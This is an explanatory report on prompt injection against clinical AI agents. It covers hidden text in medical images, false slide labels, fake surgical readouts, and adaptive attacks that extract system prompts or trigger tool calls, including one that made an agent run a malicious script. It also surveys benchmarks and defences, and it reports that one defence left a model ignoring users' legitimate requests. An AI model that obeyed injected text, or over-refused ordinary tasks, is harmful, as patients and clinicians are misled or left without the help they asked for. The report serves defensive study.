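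GPT-4o and Reka Core missed about as many cancers when the text was made faint or tiny to hide it from people as when it was clear. Faint text worked less well on the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33% of cancers with faint text and 58% with clear text, while Claude 3 Opus missed 14% with faint text and 69% with clear text. An instruction placed in the preceding image did less harm overall.

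The 14% is well below the 35% that Claude 3 Opus missed with no injection, which shows how noisy these numbers are. The 594 attacks all used the same 18 patients. Average attack success ranged from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for microscope slides, but with three patients per image type, this ranking means little. A rise from 22% to 89% is too large to be noise. But the study included no healthy patients, so it couldn't show whether text can also make a model report a cancer that isn't there.

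A much larger experiment shows that hidden text can change a model's reading of a scan. In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. When the images included a visible radiology report, every model reported a tumour in every tumour-free study. When the added text was invisible to people, the median false-alarm rate was 84%, compared with about 41% for unaltered images. Defensive instructions in the prompt lowered the hidden-text rate to 67%, but three models still reported a tumour in every tumour-free study.

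### Why a second look may not help

Clusmann and colleagues tried two simple defences. The first was a sentence in the prompt reminding the model to meet high ethical standards as a medical AI. The second was a supervisor, another copy of the model that received the first answer, searched the image for malicious content, and could replace the answer with its own. Used separately or together, the defences did not help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The only clear improvement was in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which the ethical reminder reduced successful injections from 35 to 15 of 54 scenarios (64.8% to 27.8%).

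The supervisor probably failed because it read the same image, and so the same instruction. Paul and colleagues found a similar problem in a system whose parts differ more from each other. Their agent classifies skin lesions as cancerous or not. A search tool finds the five most similar images in a library of diagnosed lesions and takes the majority diagnosis. A VLM then looks at the original image and the search results and gives its own diagnosis. A hospital might hope to catch errors by comparing the two diagnoses.

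The team added faint text to 344 test images, always contradicting the true diagnosis. In one version of the system, the software cropped the image to the lesion before searching, which kept the text large enough for the search tool to read. When at least one of the two parts was wrong in this version, both were wrong 71% of the time. The figure was 43% when the tool searched with the whole image, which shrank the text. Comparing the answers can't reveal these joint errors, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. The VLM also gave stable wrong answers more often with the search results (38–44% of cases) than alone (29%).

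A program that only looks for text did better, flagging 83% of the attacked images when set to flag 5% of clean ones. This approach suits skin photographs, which normally contain no text, but it would be much less useful for images that staff routinely write on.

### Labels with no attacker

Pathologists often write on glass slides to mark a suspicious area or note a count of lymph nodes. *A pen mark is all you need* (Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, December 2024) examined 3,795 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection. On average, 11.6% of slides in the collection's cancer groups had pen marks. In five German pathology departments, the average was 18.1%, and about two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text.

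The researchers then digitally added handwritten-style labels to 42 slides. They asked Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o for the tumour's stage, the number of lymph nodes containing cancer, or the type of mutation. Without labels, average accuracy on the three tasks was 52%, 31% and 64%. With a false label, all three models scored 0% overall. With a true label, both Claude models scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 84%.

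Labels on real slides are usually right, so relying on them can be reasonable. But a clinician may mistake the model's answer for an independent reading of the tissue when the model has only copied the pathologist's note. Correct labels would also inflate a model's score in any test that uses marked slides. Although the team asked the models to flag suspicious or conflicting input, false labels clearly increased the number of flags in only one of the three tasks.

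Even an indirect clue had a large effect. The team put the logo of an invented ovarian or prostate cancer centre on 30 slides and asked the models which of five organs the cancer came from. Accuracy was 18–43% without a logo, 90–100% with the matching logo, and 0–9% with the other centre's logo. Telling the models to look only at the tissue barely helped, and accuracy with misleading labels and logos stayed below 7%. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that the ethical reminder helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the earlier study because an order to hide a tumour looks suspicious, whereas a label on a slide looks normal. The researchers wrote all the false labels themselves, so the results don't show how often real ones mislead a model.

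Newer models have the same weakness. In April 2026, Güler and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on close-up images of 26 harmless moles and 26 melanomas. Adding one small word that named the wrong category cut accuracy from 58–62% to 0–2%. The word was equally effective in the image file's metadata, where a detector of visible text would miss it, although hospital software could easily strip metadata before sending an image.

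Stated confidence and consistency also failed as signs of reliability. With the false word present, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same or rose. The models changed their answer in 15–25% of cases when asked three times about the same unaltered image, but in at most 2% when the false word was present. A user who repeated the question to check the answer would therefore have found the wrong answer more convincing.

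Güler and colleagues call this a worst case because the attacker must know the true diagnosis to reverse it. But an attacker who only wanted to hide cancers could put the same reassuring word on every image. No model recognised more than one of the 26 melanomas labelled that way. A better reason for caution about these results is that the models did little better than guessing on the unaltered images, so their readings were already unreliable before the word was added. A model that was good at recognising melanoma might be less affected.

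### False readouts in surgical video

Zhang and colleagues collected 100 short clips from public videos of keyhole surgery and colonoscopy. The clips covered eight tasks, including spotting a polyp, bleeding, or a needle still inside the patient, and rating the surgeon's skill. The injection was a status line in the top corner that showed a wrong result and was styled like the output of surgical software. It contained no instruction, so it was a persuading injection. The team showed it in only the first frame, only the last frame, the first half of the clip, or the whole clip. They also tried typing a similar false statement into the prompt. The table gives percentage accuracy across all tasks.

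| Model | No attack | Typed in prompt | First frame | Last frame | First half | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 26 | 61 | 57 | 29 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 45 | 71 | 73 | 54 | 50 |
| o4-mini-high | 65 | 21 | 44 | 39 | 30 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70 | 21 | 39 | 59 | 26 | 16 |

A status line that stayed on screen throughout the clip lowered accuracy about as much as a false statement in the prompt. The models apparently gave words in the corner of the picture roughly the same weight as words from the user. Altering just one of the roughly 750 frames in a typical clip reduced the accuracy of o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, by more than 20 points. The software may analyse only a sample of the frames, which would give each altered frame more influence. An attacker who can change one frame of a live feed can presumably change all of them, so the results for text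 shown throughout the clip matter most.

Every clip in the main bleeding test showed bleeding, so a model could have scored 100% by always answering yes. A second test was more informative because it added ten clips without bleeding. Words falsely denying bleeding reduced correct answers on the bleeding clips from 80–100% to 42–77%, depending on the model. Words falsely reporting bleeding reduced correct answers on the clips without bleeding from 70–97% to 3–67%. Qwen2.5-VL fell to 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro held up best against both.

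The surgical team might notice an obvious status line, so the researchers also tried small red text and text disguised as a gas-flow reading. These had less effect on the two Gemini models, which still recognised bleeding 83–93% of the time. But o4-mini-high's accuracy was 50% with either the fake gas-flow reading or the obvious status line.

To see where the errors arose, the team asked the models to judge the colour, flow, source and amount of any blood before giving a verdict. Without an attack, both Gemini models got all of these right in every bleeding clip. With the false status line, they got each judgement right 70–90% of the time. o4-mini-high's accuracy fell from 73% to 37% on flow and from 73% to 33% on amount. Accuracy on colour held up fairly well in all four models.

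Zhang and colleagues conclude that the text corrupts the model's perception of the scene as well as its final decision. Alternatively, the status line may determine the model's verdict first, and the model then describes the scene to match. Its colour judgements would change least in that case too, since red fluid is hard to describe as anything else, while flow and amount leave more room for interpretation. One safeguard the team proposes is an alarm when the intermediate judgements contradict the verdict. This looks weaker under either explanation, because the injection often changed both.

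Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. Under attack, it raised the share of correct verdicts from 42% to 67% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 57% to 70% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77% either way. For o4-mini-high, the share fell from 50% to 37%, though its accuracy without an attack also fell, from 80% to 73%. All these figures come from ten clips that each model saw three times, so a single clip can change a score by ten points, and the differences between models could easily be chance.

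### Orders to newer models

A false label seems to answer the user's question, whereas an order to do something else competes with that question, and newer models resist such orders better. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (September 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 100 scanned documents. The user asked an ordinary question about each document, while the injected text was meant to make the model reveal private details from its system prompt or call a particular software tool with exactly the right settings.

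Plain-language orders written into the image never extracted private details from these three models. They triggered the intended tool call in 9% of cases with GPT-5.5, 0% with Claude and 18% with Gemini. The single word in Güler's study had misled two of these three models almost every time. Developers may have made more progress against orders in images than against false information in them, although the two studies used very different tasks.

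The resistance to orders was overcome by an adaptive attack, in which another AI model kept revising the text based on the target model's answers. The table shows the share of the 100 cases in which this attack succeeded.

| Model | Revealed private details | Made the exact tool call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 85% |

This attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights, but needs up to 1,600 tries per image and, for these figures, also knew the user's question. Weaker attackers succeeded less often. When the team showed the images developed against Claude to the other two models, the tool call succeeded in 20% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 39% with Gemini. With text developed for a different document and question, it succeeded in 30% and 56%. An outsider who sends a scan to a hospital would be in a similar position.

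Hiding the text also reduced the attack's success more than it had in 2024, at least with two of the models. With letters 8 pixels high, tool-call success fell to 5% for GPT-5.5 and 7% for Claude, and it fell to zero for both when the text nearly matched its background. Gemini still made the call in 76–77% of cases. An attacker may not need to hide the text if software processes incoming documents before anyone opens them.

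The team tried seven simple defences, and none brought the attack's success rate close to zero on all three models. The most consistent defence was to have a separate model extract the text from the image and label it as untrusted. This reduced successful tool calls to 21% for GPT-5.5, 6% for Claude and 5% for Gemini. Halving the image's resolution and enlarging it again worked well for GPT-5.5 (4%) but not for Gemini (57%), and on a medical scan it could also erase small abnormalities. The team had developed the images against undefended models, so an attacker who adapted to the defences would probably do better.

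Chen and colleagues placed each image in the user's message, as happens when a clinician uploads a scan. They expect the attack to work less well if the image arrives as a tool result, because developers train models to give tool results less authority. The discharge assistant would receive the scans it fetches from the record as tool results.

An injected image can also make a text injection more effective. The team simulated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, connected to a public chat channel, and tried to make it overwrite its configuration files. The agent's standing instructions warned it not to obey outsiders. Adding an image to the text raised the success rate from 0% to 90% with GPT-5.5 and from 32% to 100% with Gemini. The agent loads its configuration files into its system prompt at every launch, so the attacker's words gain the highest authority and stay there until someone notices.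 The researchers then used one of the images on a real OpenClaw agent and got it to download and run a malicious script.

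## What can an injection do when the model can act through tools?

The attack on OpenClaw did damage because the agent could write files and run programs. A model that only answers questions can mislead a reader, who may still notice the mistake, but an agent can send a message or change a record before anyone has checked its output. The harm from an injection therefore depends on both what the agent's tools can reach and how easily the model is fooled.

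### From a sentence to a tool call

A language model can't send an email or open a record by itself. It only writes text, and some of that text is a tool call, which names a tool and the values to use with it, such as a recipient and a message. In the discharge assistant, once the software has added an injected letter to the model's input, an action can follow in three steps:

1. The model predicts what comes next. If it takes the injection to be part of its task, it writes the tool call that the attacker wants, perhaps a message to an outside address.
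2. The software checks that the call has the right format and runs it with the permissions of the clinician who asked for the discharge.
3. The software appends the result to the input, and the model carries on with the discharge summary.

The messaging system receives a valid request from an authorised account, so it sends the message. This is why Narisetty and colleagues call injection in an agent a problem of authorisation rather than content. The message is harmful only because nobody with the right to request it did so. A filter for harmful language might miss it, since clinicians send patient summaries to outside addresses every day.

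The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker could send the same email, containing a hidden instruction to forward the user's messages, to a thousand inboxes.

### What data theft requires

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text in which the attacker can place instructions, and can send data out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the model follows every injection it reads.

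The discharge assistant has all three, since it reads the patient's record, opens letters from outside and sends messages. The hospital could remove the messaging tool, but data can also leave in ways that are easy to overlook. A web search sends its search terms to an outside server. A chat window that loads images automatically will request whatever web address the model writes, and that address can contain patient data.

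EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the combination in a widely used product. Copilot could read a user's work files and also emails from strangers. Aim Labs, a security team, disclosed in June 2025 that an attacker could email a prompt that made Copilot leak the user's information. Armitage (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks*, calls it the first documented "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim did not have to click anything. Greshake and colleagues had described this kind of emailed attack in 2023, when few assistants had access to much private data. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw and no customers were affected, so EchoLeak is evidence of a vulnerability but not of a theft. Armitage, a GP, points out that a practice holds thousands of full records, including mental health and safeguarding information, and that a successful attack on its agent could expose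 them all.

The rule of three applies only to data theft. To change an order or delete an allergy, an attacker needs only untrusted text and a tool that can write to the record. Blocking all of the assistant's outgoing messages would protect patients' privacy, but a forged letter could still alter their treatment.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Most papers that propose defences cite results on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which researchers can attack an agent safely. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. It has four environments, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) lists as Workspace (email, calendar and cloud storage), Banking, Travel and Slack (team messaging). That paper reports over 900 pairs of user and injected tasks, so the benchmark has presumably grown.

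In one such combination, the user might ask the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, while the injection tells it to send calendar entries to an outside server. The benchmark places the injection inside realistic content, such as the body of an email. After the run, a program checks whether an email went out or money moved in the simulated environment. Because no model judges the answer, AgentDojo avoids the disagreements between judging models that made MPIB's severity ratings unreliable. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used this method to score 13 models from six providers in all four environments, based on the final state and the record of tool calls.

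AgentDojo measures utility as the share of user tasks that the agent completes, and security by the attack success rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the injected task. Either number alone would be misleading, since an agent that refused to open any email would be very secure but almost useless. A weak agent can also look secure because it can't complete the attacker's task, so the benchmark also presents the injected tasks as ordinary user requests to check whether the agent can do them.

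Prompt injection attacks often succeed against agents that have no defence. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of a defence called Progent, in which attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without it. In their own tests of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the undefended rate was 25.8%. This rate may be lower because the small model failed at more of the injected tasks, rather than because it is safer.

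AgentDojo is at best a rough guide to hospital agents. None of its environments is clinical, and its checks can show that a message went to the wrong address but not whether a drafted dose suits the patient. *AgentDojo* describes its attacks as relatively simple and leaves images to future work.

Its untrusted text also differs from a referral letter, which contains instructions the agent should follow. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark by Li and colleagues, comes closer. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it includes helpful third-party instructions and longer tasks in which the agent has to revise its plan. But its tasks concern shopping, daily life and GitHub, so it doesn't test clinical judgement either.

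### Why one attempt is the wrong measure

In late 2025, the most resistant commercial model was probably Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers succeeded against it 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes these figures to a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm, on which attacks against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the same figures to Gray Swan's adaptive coding tests, which Anthropic lists separately from the benchmark in its report on the model. The Decoder is more likely to be right, because the figures came with results for rival models, and Anthropic's tables of adaptive coding tests usually cover only its own models.

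If every attempt had the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, p = 4.7% would give a 38% chance of at least one success after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates of 33.6% and 63.0% are lower, which suggests that the scenarios differ greatly in vulnerability. In some, an injection succeeds within a few attempts, while in others all hundred fail. The single-attempt average hides this variation, so it understates the risk from an attacker who can find the weak scenarios.

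The same formula shows why a small success rate is not reassuring when attempts are easy to repeat. If a malicious letter has a 0.1% chance of fooling a hospital's agent, someone who sent 1,000 letters to different hospitals would have a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts were independent. Anthropic objects that real attackers usually don't know how a target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This objection is fair for 1,000 letters sent to one hospital, but less convincing when each hospital receives only one, because nobody sees the pattern.

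The success rate of prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, depended heavily on what the agent was doing. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1%.

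### Current models on the shared benchmark

Gray Swan built a benchmark for indirect injection with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. It contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked on many models. The attacks are designed to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. The table gives the percentage chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts, as reported by Anthropic in September 2026.

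| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

The best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, against which attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic chose which results to publish, but Gray Swan ran the tests and did so without the Claude models' special protections against injection. Fable 5.1 was again weakest when operating a computer through its screen, where the 15-attempt rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when the model called tools directly. This could matter to hospitals with old record systems that an agent can operate only by clicking.

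These rates go out of date quickly. When Anthropic released Opus 5, its rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. By September, it was 4.8%, but Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results. It had also begun testing with a filter that sends some requests to an older model. The filter made little difference on the benchmark, so most of the increase probably came from the added scenarios and attacks. A hospital that had relied on the first figure would have underestimated its risk by more than half.

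OpenAI's published results are less reassuring. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacked directly in the chat, but that attacks succeeded more often when they came through tools and outside content. The discharge assistant receives most of its untrusted text this way.

### When the attacker can practise

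Gray Swan also has an automated attacker called Shade, which improves its attacks by trial and error. Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models on a set of test scenarios, then runs it on newer models in the same scenarios. In the coding test, it gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. In 2026, Gray Swan built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All four models used step-by-step reasoning. The probes in the last column check tool results for injections before the model acts on them.

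| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26 (31) | 56.87 (38) | 12.80 (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70 (31) | 86.87 (40) | 34.09 (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68 (27) | 90.93 (40) | 18.21 (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3 (7) | 19.47 (36) | 15.76 (35) |

Opus 5 looked secure against the earlier attacker but failed almost every time against the stronger one. The probes then blocked most individual attempts but fully protected hardly any scenarios. With Fable 5.1, they cut the share of successful attempts from 57% to 13%, while the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. A single successful attempt can leak a patient's record, even if many earlier ones failed.

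The figures for Fable 5.1 are hard to interpret because a filter passes requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. For those requests, customers using the newer model get the older model's resistance to injection. In the stronger test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks occurred in its responses. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but these may have contained the less aggressive attacks because the filter had diverted the others.

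Anthropic regards this test as very permissive, since the attacker trained on the exact scenarios it was tested on. A criminal who sends letters to an unfamiliar hospital would do worse, even after practising on the same commercial model. But the benchmark probably understates the risk, because its attacks are fixed. The real risk most likely lies between 1% and 57%, a range too wide to support a safety case.

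Results were much better in the test where the model operated a computer through its screen. Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, in two of 14 scenarios. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6, 78.6% and 57.1%, match 11 and 8 out of 14, so they probably come from a test of the same size. If the scenarios were also the same, the number breached without safeguards fell from 11 to 2 in seven months. Changes in the attacker could explain part of that drop.

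Anthropic's strongest safeguard, auto mode, combines the probes with a second program that blocks dangerous tool calls. In 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, and none succeeded in auto mode. But the attacks came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to auto mode. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

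Resistance to injection has clearly improved since late 2025, at least in Anthropic's models, but it isn't guaranteed. OpenAI has said that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as quoted by Narisetty and colleagues. All of these tests count unauthorised actions, so they don't show how often an agent would draft the wrong order because a letter had led it to treat that order as correct.

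### Criminal use and harm to patients

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals are developing tools for attacking AI agents this way. This is weaker evidence than a confirmed theft would be, because it does not show that the tools have been used successfully. But such tools would make attacks easy to repeat, and a low success rate offers little protection against many attempts.

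There seems to be no publicly documented case of an injection harming a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, cites experts who think an outsider could take over a physician's agent and use it to look up sensitive information and move between clinical systems, but he gives no example of this happening. Armitage's warning about GP records is also hypothetical.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence of safety. Until recently, few hospitals had agents with much authority, so attackers have had few targets. Harm would also be hard to recognise. If an injected letter led an agent to omit an allergy from a summary, the result would look like an ordinary mistake by the software or the clinician who signed it. The physicians in Hauke's study flagged almost none of the omissions caused by hidden instructions. To find the real cause, an investigator would need the exact text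 the model had read, and many hospitals may not keep it.

### What hospitals let agents do

According to Armitage, health services are giving AI agents jobs that include triage, suggesting diagnoses and treatment, writing records, producing discharge summaries, registering patients and scheduling appointments, often in combination with speech recognition. An agent with access to the record could also read incoming letters and arrange investigations by itself. This use is the most exposed to injection, because a letter from an outsider would trigger the agent's actions.

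Bettelheim reports on a survey that the security company Imprivata published in 2026, covering 250 people responsible for security and AI strategy in healthcare. In the survey, 28% of organisations had agents in regular use and another 44% were piloting or testing them, and 88% of respondents expected agents to do clinical and administrative work with at least some autonomy. Bettelheim adds that broad access to health records, billing and communication systems could lead to agents removing information, changing passwords or modifying doctors' orders.

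Of the respondents, 72% said that staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. A single unauthorised tool in a large hospital would be enough for a respondent to say yes, so the figure isn't the share of agents that are unapproved. The question also covered AI tools in general, many of which can't take actions. Imprivata sells products for controlling access to hospital systems, so it benefits from alarm about unapproved tools. Even if the true figure is much lower, many hospitals could still have agents that their security staff don't know about.

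Injection is a particular problem with unapproved agents because the main protection is to limit what an agent can reach. Security staff can't remove one of the three conditions for data theft from an agent they don't know about. An agent that a doctor connects to a work account will usually have all of the doctor's permissions, including those it doesn't need. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, proposes credentials that let an agent do only one task for a specified time. An agent with such credentials couldn't open the record after finishing a discharge, even if the next letter it read contained an instruction to do so.

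## Can a model learn to keep instructions and data apart?

Narrow credentials limit the damage after an injection succeeds. Input separation aims to stop it from succeeding, by training or prompting the model to treat text such as a referral letter as data, never as instructions. The simplest methods change only the wording of the prompt, while more ambitious ones retrain the model or alter how it represents each token. Several of these defences brought attack success close to zero on fixed tests, but then failed against attackers who knew how the defences worked.

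### Marking the data in the prompt

The easiest method is to put delimiters, such as a row of symbols, around the data and to state in the system prompt that everything between them is data. But an attacker who guesses the closing row can write it into the middle of a letter, which makes the rest of the letter seem to come from outside the data. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tested this on two undefended models with 7 billion weights. A plain added instruction succeeded 5–6% of the time, compared with 96% for text that used the real delimiters to imitate a completed exchange.

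Software can also use prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the data so that the model reads the legitimate request last. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, spotlighting, as marking the trusted text with special delimiters and telling the model to pay it extra attention. Other versions mark the untrusted text instead. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% when they tested prompt sandwiching and spotlighting against AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

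Both methods require few resources and work with any model. However, the rule about the markers is also text in the prompt, and nothing forces the model to prioritize it over a persuasive paragraph further down.

### Training the model to rank its sources

In 2024, Wallace and other researchers at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy, a way of training a model to follow the system prompt over the user, and the user over a tool result, when their instructions conflict. OpenAI first deployed it in GPT-4o mini.

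For the discharge assistant, a vendor's rule against sending records to outside addresses would outrank the clinician's request, which would outrank the letter. Taken literally, though, this ranking applies only when instructions conflict. An injected request to send a copy of the summary to one more address doesn't obviously conflict with a clinician's request to prepare a discharge.

Tests of GPT-4o mini gave very different results. *SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) placed a simple injection in the output of a dummy tool, and it succeeded 1% of the time. Jia and colleagues tried stronger existing attacks, which scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 on two benchmarks, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Neither team adapted its attacks to the model.

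### Separators that an attacker can't type

The StruQ paper compares prompt injection to a trick on early payphones. The telephone network carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, and a toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce the tone that meant a caller had hung up. Anyone with the whistle could make free calls. Phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel.

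StruQ tries to give a language model two channels in three steps:

1. The software marks the start of the instruction, the data and the answer with reserved tokens that have no other use.
2. A filter deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of these tokens. It runs repeatedly, because deleting one string can join the text on either side into another.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model to follow instructions only in the instruction part.

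Half of the training examples are ordinary. A quarter have an instruction from another example added to the data, and the last quarter have a fake completed exchange and a new instruction added to it. Examples without any data stay unchanged. The target is always the answer to the original instruction, so the model learns to ignore the added text.

The first two steps provide something close to the database's guarantee, because a letter can't contain a real separator and the software can identify exactly where the data begins. The third step only makes the model more likely to keep instructions and data apart, so an attacker who can't forge the separator may still find words that the model treats as an instruction.

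The team tested whether an injection could make the model print a particular word. Hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time on the two trained models. Attacks that another language model wrote and repeatedly revised succeeded 9% of the time on one and 36% on the other. The most effective attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), succeeded 58% and 56% of the time. It uses the target's weights to calculate which token changes would make the attacker's answer more likely. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed.

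### Teaching the model which answer to avoid

*SecAlign* traces StruQ's weakness to its training objective. StruQ raises the probability of the right answer, but a model can write so many different answers that this may barely affect the probability of the one the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore shows the model both the right answer and the attacker's, and trains it to prefer the right one.

Suppose an example asks for a summary of a letter, and the researchers add a question about the largest planet to the letter. The whole input is x, the summary is the preferred answer y_w, and "Jupiter" is the answer to avoid, y_l. Training minimises this quantity, known as the direct preference optimisation loss:

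L = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)] )

π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale (the team used 0.1). At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, the expression in the large brackets is 0, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training leaves the summary's probability unchanged and lowers the natural logarithm of the other answer's probability by 30, the expression becomes 3 and the loss falls to about 0.05. Making the summary more likely also reduces the loss. The comparison with the frozen copy discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

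The method needs no human labelling, because the answer to avoid is the correct answer to the other example. In a model with 7 billion weights, the average log-probability of the injected answer fell to about −140 with StruQ and −300 with SecAlign, while that of the preferred answer was unaffected. The strongest of three automated attacks succeeded against SecAlign 1% of the time on one model and 8% on another, compared with 27% and 45% against StruQ. But nearly all of these tests placed the same injected request, to print one word, at the end of the data.

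### Ignoring the user by mistake

SecAlign can make a model ignore legitimate instructions. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama-3.3-70B in *Meta-SecAlign*, the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The training had always placed the injection at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction. At the start of an AgentDojo task, the last instruction is the user's own request, and the model often gave no response.

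Meta-SecAlign places about half of the injections at the beginning instead. It also uses the model's own earlier answers as training targets, so that training doesn't push the model towards another model's style. With both changes, the 70-billion-weight Llama model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model, and attack success fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. The gain in completed tasks is specific to this model, which had tended to get stuck in loops before the training. On three other models, the same training slightly reduced the number of tasks completed.

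In another test, more relevant to referral letters, models had to reword sentences containing commands without carrying the commands out. The undefended model did this correctly 19.8% of the time and Meta-SecAlign 78.9% of the time. This suggests that the training taught the model to process an instruction as content, which is what summarising "repeat the potassium in a week" requires. It doesn't show that the model would include the potassium test in a plan, which is a different task. There is also no reason to expect the training to help much with a false statement in a medical question, since that contains no instruction to ignore.

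The method also relies on the software to label each part of the input correctly, and the software can't do this when a clinician pastes a letter into the chat.

### A different representation for data

Training encourages a model to treat text according to its label, but the label doesn't normally change how each word is first represented. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and "stop" normally has the same embedding in a clinician's request as in a letter. The model has to infer from the surrounding tokens whether the word is part of an instruction or part of the data.

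*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes this first step. It groups the numbers in each data token's embedding into pairs and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. The rotation adds no weights and preserves the relationships between data tokens, so the model can still use most of what it learned in pretraining. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 52,000 ordinary examples that contained no attacks.

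To measure the effect, they used a test that Zverev and others had developed earlier. It contains 9,160 pairs of instructions and data, each with an unrelated extra instruction called a probe. The tester puts the probe in the instruction part on one run and in the data part on another:

Separation score = probes followed as instructions but ignored as data / probes followed as instructions

The score counts only probes that the model can follow, so a weak model cannot score well simply by failing to follow them. In the earlier study, no model reliably separated instructions from data, and neither better prompts nor fine-tuning solved the problem. Models with ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than the same models trained with ordinary delimiters.

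It also reduced attack success, though less impressively. Averaged over six models, the rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on the most favourable of four sets of indirect injections and from 45% to 36% on the least favourable. All the attacks were fixed in advance and limited to a single exchange.

Simple classifiers could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer of an ASIDE model, whereas an ordinary model needed several layers to separate them. The rotation also affects behaviour, because ASIDE models followed injected text almost twice as often when the researchers gave it the instruction embedding. But the models still followed many injections that carried a readable data label, so the label is evidently not enough to stop a model from acting on injected text.

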